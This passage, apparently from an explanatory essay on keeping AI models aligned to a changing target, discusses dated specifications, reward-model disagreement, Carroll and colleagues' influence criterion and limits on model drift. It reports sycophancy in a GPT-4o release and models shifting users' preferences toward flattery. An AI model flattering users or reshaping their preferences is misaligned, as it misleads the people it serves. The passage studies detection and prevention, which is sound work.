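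Dated versions of a written specification help when people revise a target on purpose. If the old version allowed a joke in a serious conversation and the new one forbids it, developers know when the target changed and can judge each checkpoint by the version in force at the time. But a specification has no effect on a release until someone turns it into a test. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025, but OpenAI had no release test for it. People can also reinterpret a rule without changing its wording, as the two practitioners did with proper nouns, so each version should come with graded examples.

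Another approach is to train several reward models on ratings from different groups or periods and track how much they disagree. Growing disagreement would suggest that the model is producing answers for which the target is uncertain. In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI's primary reward and the user-feedback reward probably disagreed about flattering answers, and logging this might have drawn attention to the conflict before launch. Agreement is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, because if all the raters enjoy flattery, every reward model will learn to score it highly.

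Carroll and colleagues propose a strict version for people whose preferences can change. A system's policy $\pi$ is acceptable only if every reward function expects at least as much from it as from doing nothing:

$$EU_\theta(\pi)\ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})\quad\text{for all }\theta$$

Here $EU_\theta$ is the expected total reward according to $R_\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. The rule does not require choosing between Bob before and after his conversion, but in his case only doing nothing satisfies it. For model updates, developers could use a fixed earlier version in place of inaction.

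Limits on change need even less agreement. If a model may move by at most a certain distance from a reference version, then

$$|b_t-\tau_t|\le|b_0-\tau_0|+|b_t-b_0|+|\tau_t-\tau_0|$$

A model that starts within 2 units of the target and moves by at most 3 stays within 5 units of it, provided the target does not move. Developers can enforce this limit on movement without knowing the target, but the guarantee still depends on how close the reference version was to the target. Like a KL penalty, the limit also restricts improvements, and it will miss rare habits such as the goblin metaphors unless it applies to specific traits.

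Developers could instead limit the model's influence on people. Carroll and colleagues define influence as any difference from how preferences would have developed without the system. They consider a rule that forbids all such influence, but in most of their examples the rule leaves inaction as the only option. Their definition may be more useful for measurement. Developers could give some randomly chosen people access to the model, withhold it from others, and later have both groups grade the same set of old answers. If the group with access had become more tolerant of flattery and the other group had not, the model would be the likely cause. This comparison would become harder as more people used chatbots, because the same models would also have influenced the friends, colleagues and news sources of the group without access.
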